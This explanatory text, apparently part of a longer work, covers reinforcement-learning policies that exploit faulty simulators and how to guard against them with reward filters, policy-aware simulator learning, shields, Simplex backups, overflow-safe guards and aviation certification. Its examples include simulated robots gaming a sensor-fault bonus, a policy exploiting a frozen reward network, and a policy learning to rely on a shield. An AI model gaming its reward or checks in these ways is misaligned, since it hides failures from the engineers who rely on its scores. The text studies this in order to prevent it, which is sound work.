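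One of the seven test tasks was a simulated four-legged robot with a sensor fault. On a real robot, violent footfalls can overload the accelerometers and make the robot appear to move faster than it does. The researchers imitated this by adding a bonus of ten times the contact force whenever that force exceeded 400 and the forward speed exceeded 3.5, in the simulator's units. The bonus was worth at least 4,000 points in a single step, while running at that speed normally earns only a few. A copy trained on such a transition learns to hit the ground hard at the expense of running. The reward network has not learned the bonus, so this copy gets a lower score and the learner discards the transition.

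Over ten runs, the filtered policies performed about as well as policies trained on the correct reward, and the unfiltered ones did worse. Training took 206 minutes with the filter instead of 68. Across the three robot tasks, the filter slowed training by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2.

Much of the protection may come from the reward network rather than the filter. Opryshko and colleagues also tried freezing the network after early training and learning only from its predictions, without checking any transitions. This matched training on the correct reward in five of the seven tasks, including all three robot tasks. In one run with the four-legged robot, however, the policy exploited errors in the frozen network, and its true performance collapsed while its predicted return rose far above any achievable value.

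The filter needs early data without exploits. Random motion provided such data for the robots because it rarely combined high speed with hard impacts. But Feldt's search found the overflow almost immediately, so early data from his simulator would probably have contained false zeros, and the reward network would have learned to predict them. The threshold can also let small exploits through. For the four-legged robot it was 2 points, so an exploit worth 1 extra point per step could add 1,000 points over 1,000 steps without triggering a check.

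Most of the experiments also used the environment's own physics to compare the two copies. If an integration error makes a robot run faster, its simulated speed really is higher, so the filter is likely to accept the exploit. Opryshko and colleagues' paper shows the same weakness in a simpler task, where a bucket makes dry tomatoes look watered. The filter worked there only when the researchers gave it a model of the tomatoes' true state. The method's mathematical guarantee does not remove this problem. If every estimated return is within ε of the intended return, accepting a transition can lower the resulting policy's intended return by at most 2ε, but a faulty simulator can make ε very large.

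### Correcting the simulator where the policy goes

Faulty motion requires a better simulator. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, consider simulators that learn from data, and propose judging them by their worst error in any policy's return. In terms of the intended return J and the implemented return Ĵ, they look for the simulator that minimises

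max over π of |J(π) − Ĵ(π)|

Most learned simulators instead minimise their average prediction error on recorded data. This offers weak protection, because a policy can spend its time in situations that are rare in the data. Dann and colleagues measure this with a coverage constant κ, defined so that no policy visits any state-action pair more than κ times as often as it appears in the data. If a policy spends 20% of its time in situations that make up 0.1% of the data, κ is at least 200. Their bound on the error in a policy's return grows in proportion to κ, and it gives no guarantee if the data omit those situations.

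The method finds the missing situations by training another policy in the real environment, with the simulator's prediction error as its reward. This policy learns to reach the states where the simulator is most wrong, and the simulator then trains on the data the policy collects. Dann and colleagues prove that the error in any policy's return is at most a constant times the highest total prediction error that a policy can accumulate. Because this is an upper bound, the search may also spend time on errors that do not affect the return. In their experiments on continuous control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Policies trained only in the simulator then reached near-optimal performance in the environment it imitated.

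For an aircraft brake, the error-seeking policy would have to run on real equipment, and it might tend to issue violent commands that could break that equipment. To limit this risk, a team could use a test rig and raise the permitted force gradually. The search for errors could also help locate an overflow in a hand-written physics engine, but a programmer would have to fix it.

### Shields and backup controllers

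A shield checks each command before it reaches the machine. It accepts the command only if the machine could still stay safe afterwards, and otherwise replaces it.

Suppose a 10,000 kg aircraft is moving at 70 metres per second with 100 metres of runway left, and the braking force must not exceed 250 kN. The aircraft has 24.5 MJ of kinetic energy. Full braking over the last 90 metres can remove 22.5 MJ, so the brake must remove at least 2 MJ in the next 10 metres, which takes an average force of 200 kN. The shield therefore accepts commands that produce between 200 and 250 kN. It raises weaker commands to 200 kN and lowers stronger ones to 250 kN.

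This calculation relies on a correct model of how brake pressure produces force. If the team takes that model from a faulty simulator, the shield will have the same fault.

A shield can also run during training. If Feldt's simulator had limited every command to a pressure the real brake could produce, his programs might never have reached the overflow. But a policy trained with a shield can learn to depend on it, for example by commanding no pressure and leaving the shield to stop the aircraft at the last moment. Deducting points for each replaced command discourages this. Engineers should also log replacements in service, because a shield that intervenes on most landings suggests the policy learned the wrong behaviour.

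A Simplex design combines the learned policy with a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. The policy normally has control. A monitor switches to the backup before the plant leaves the region from which the backup can recover. A reachability tool can help to compute this region. For the brake, the backup might follow a fixed pressure schedule based on the aircraft's weight. Engineers then need to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch, but not the neural network.

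The monitor has to allow for delays. If switching takes 0.1 seconds, an aircraft at 70 metres per second travels another 7 metres before the backup takes over.

Neither a shield nor a Simplex design makes a policy good at its task. A policy that learned to jitter a simulated robot's feet because of a contact fault might never do anything dangerous, so the guards would not stop it even though the real robot went nowhere.

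### Arithmetic that fails safely

Guards need rules for numbers that overflow or become undefined. The right response depends on what the number is for.

| Quantity | Response to overflow | Response to NaN |
|---|---|---|
| Force in the training simulator | Stop the run and save the inputs | Stop the run and save the inputs |
| Brake command | Saturate at the limit for that aircraft | Switch to the backup controller |
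| Force reading used by a guard | Saturate, and treat the maximum as a violation | Treat as a violation |

Capping a brake command at the hardware's maximum may not be safe. A force of 360 kN would slow a 4,000 kg aircraft at about 9 g, more than three times the 2.8 g limit in Feldt's requirements. The program should therefore use a lower force cap for lighter aircraft.

Stopping on overflow makes sense in a simulator, where engineers can examine the saved inputs and fix the fault. A controller cannot stop while it is landing an aircraft, so it needs a backup that, unlike the one on the first Ariane 5, does not share the faulty code.

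### A guard that reads the same wrong number

Suppose a conversion routine stores the brake's cable force in units of 10 newtons, as a signed 16-bit integer. The team took the routine from a smaller brake, whose forces never came near the format's maximum of 327.67 kN. Both the policy and the guard use the routine's output, and the guard should cut the pressure when the force exceeds 360 kN.

A true force of 400 kN is 40,000 units, which wraps around to −25,536, or about −255 kN. The guard compares this value with 360 kN and does nothing. It can never act, because the routine cannot output a force above 327.67 kN. The policy receives a reading far below the force it is trying to reach, so it may increase the pressure further. A Simplex backup that used the same reading could make the same mistake.

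Rejecting negative forces would catch this case but miss larger forces that wrap around to positive values. For example, 700 kN is 70,000 units, which wraps around to 4,464 units, a plausible force of about 45 kN. If the training software used the same routine, the policy may have learned that extremely hard braking carries no penalty.

An independent guard could calculate deceleration from the speed of the cable drum instead. If an aircraft slows from 70 to 64 metres per second over 10 metres, its average deceleration is about 40 metres per second squared, or 4.1 g. That exceeds the 2.8 g limit, whatever value the force routine returns. The speed sensor and its code must not share components with the force measurement.

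Adding controllers gives less protection than it seems to if they fail in the same situations. Feldt formed all 120 groups of three from his ten best brake programs and took a majority vote on whether each landing succeeded. Only 41 groups did better than their best member. The largest improvement reduced failures from 559 to 444 in 10,000 landings. If three programs with the top ten's average failure rate had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on only about 89 of the 10,000 landings. Feldt counted the votes after each landing, and he notes that voting during the landing might have prevented more failures.

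### What certification asks of a simulator

To certify a system, a team must show a regulator why it is safe enough. The established rules for aircraft software assume that people wrote the program. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It requires engineers to trace requirements to code and test the code against them, and its rules are stricter where a failure would do more harm. A neural network's individual weights don't correspond to separate requirements. A single test landing may also run almost all of the network's code, so code coverage reveals little about its behaviour.

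DO-178C allows some tests on a simulated flight computer, but the team must account for errors that the simulation could miss. Its formal-methods supplement, DO-333, lets proofs replace some tests if the method is sound and the team justifies its assumptions. In a closed-loop proof, one of those assumptions is that the plant model matches the real brake.

The companion document DO-330 covers software tools. If a tool replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output, it needs qualification, which is evidence that it is reliable enough for its purpose. The rules are strictest for tools that could introduce an error into the flight software and lighter for those that could only fail to detect one. A simulator used for testing could fail to detect an error, but one used for training helps determine the policy's parameters, which become part of the flight software, so a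 regulator could reasonably apply the stricter rules to it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar approach to AI-based tools. In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) explains that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, the tool's qualification should match the risk. This principle could apply directly to a learned simulator.

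EASA is still developing its rules for machine learning. Its first regulatory proposal, from November 2025, responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would build this framework into the regulations for particular areas of aviation (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). A draft concept paper of June 2026 addresses reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present, and EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August. The following month, Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

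In its conference paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system works throughout its declared operating conditions, and for controls on the quality and representativeness of its training data. In reinforcement learning, the simulator generates most of this data. A team would therefore have to show that the simulator is accurate both in ordinary operation and in the states the policy visits.

Industry is also writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Warwick reports in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the bodies responsible, EUROCAE and SAE International, had concluded that existing aeronautical standards were inadequate for certifying safety-critical AI. In August 2025, they aimed to publish the new standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but the working group's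 page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate analysis of the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning is due on 30 June 2027, so the first edition is unlikely to settle what a training simulator must demonstrate.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety and AI in road vehicles and calls for developers to justify their confidence in the tools they use to build AI models. The older car-safety standard ISO 26262 rates a tool by whether its faults could introduce or hide an error, and by how likely the team is to notice. Under this approach, a simulator that can make dangerous braking look safe would need strong independent checks.

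*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* proposes more specific rules. Regulators would examine the environment along with the choice of algorithm, the available actions and the hazards. The requirements would depend on how much autonomy the system has and how serious a failure would be.

### An assurance case for the aircraft brake

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing assurance method for machine learning to reinforcement learning and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding. A similar argument could support a learned version of Feldt's brake. The main claim would be that the brake stops every permitted aircraft within 335 metres without exceeding the limits on force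 and deceleration.

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | If the simulator is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements describe a safe landing | Expert review against the brake's specification | Still supported |
| The simulator matches the real brake | Measurements on a test rig, shorter time steps, code analysis | False |
| The policy meets the requirements | Simulated landings, falsification, closed-loop proof | Unsupported, unless a proof uses a separately checked plant model |
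| The flight computer runs the policy correctly | Bounds on rounding, tests on the actual hardware | Still supported |
| The guard protects the aircraft if the policy fails | Proof of the backup controller, independent speed sensor | Unsupported if the guard's limits came from the simulator |

One error in the simulator can therefore undermine three of the five claims. Feldt warned about this single point of failure and compared it to a specification shared by several teams of programmers. If the specification is wrong, every team can write a program that meets it but does the wrong task.

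Feldt's 10,000 test landings covered 100 aircraft masses at 100 speeds each. They could support the claim about the policy, but because they ran in a simulator, they couldn't show that the simulator matched the brake. The simulator left out the inertia of the hydraulic system and the oscillations caused by the stretching tape, so a policy that changed the pressure abruptly could work well in simulation and badly on real equipment. The time step was also coarse, at 62.5 milliseconds. An aircraft moving at 100 metres per second travels 6.25 metres in that time, so the simulator calculated its motion only once or twice between brake commands.

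A perfect score can even be evidence against the simulator. Suppose engineers put the chance of a hidden fault at 10%. If there is a fault, training is certain to produce a perfect score, and if there isn't, it does so 5% of the time. After a perfect score, the chance of a fault is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

More landings in the same simulator would not lower this number if the fault hides every failure. Feldt was right to be suspicious of his early results.

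Physical tests can check the simulator directly. A team could pull a weighted sled into the cable, let the policy control the brake, and compare the measured forces with the predicted ones. The tests should start with a light sled at low speed and include the policy's most extreme commands. Sixty successful runs on randomly chosen landings would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 5%. But one run in which the sensor measured 300 kN when the simulator predicted zero would be enough to reject the simulator.
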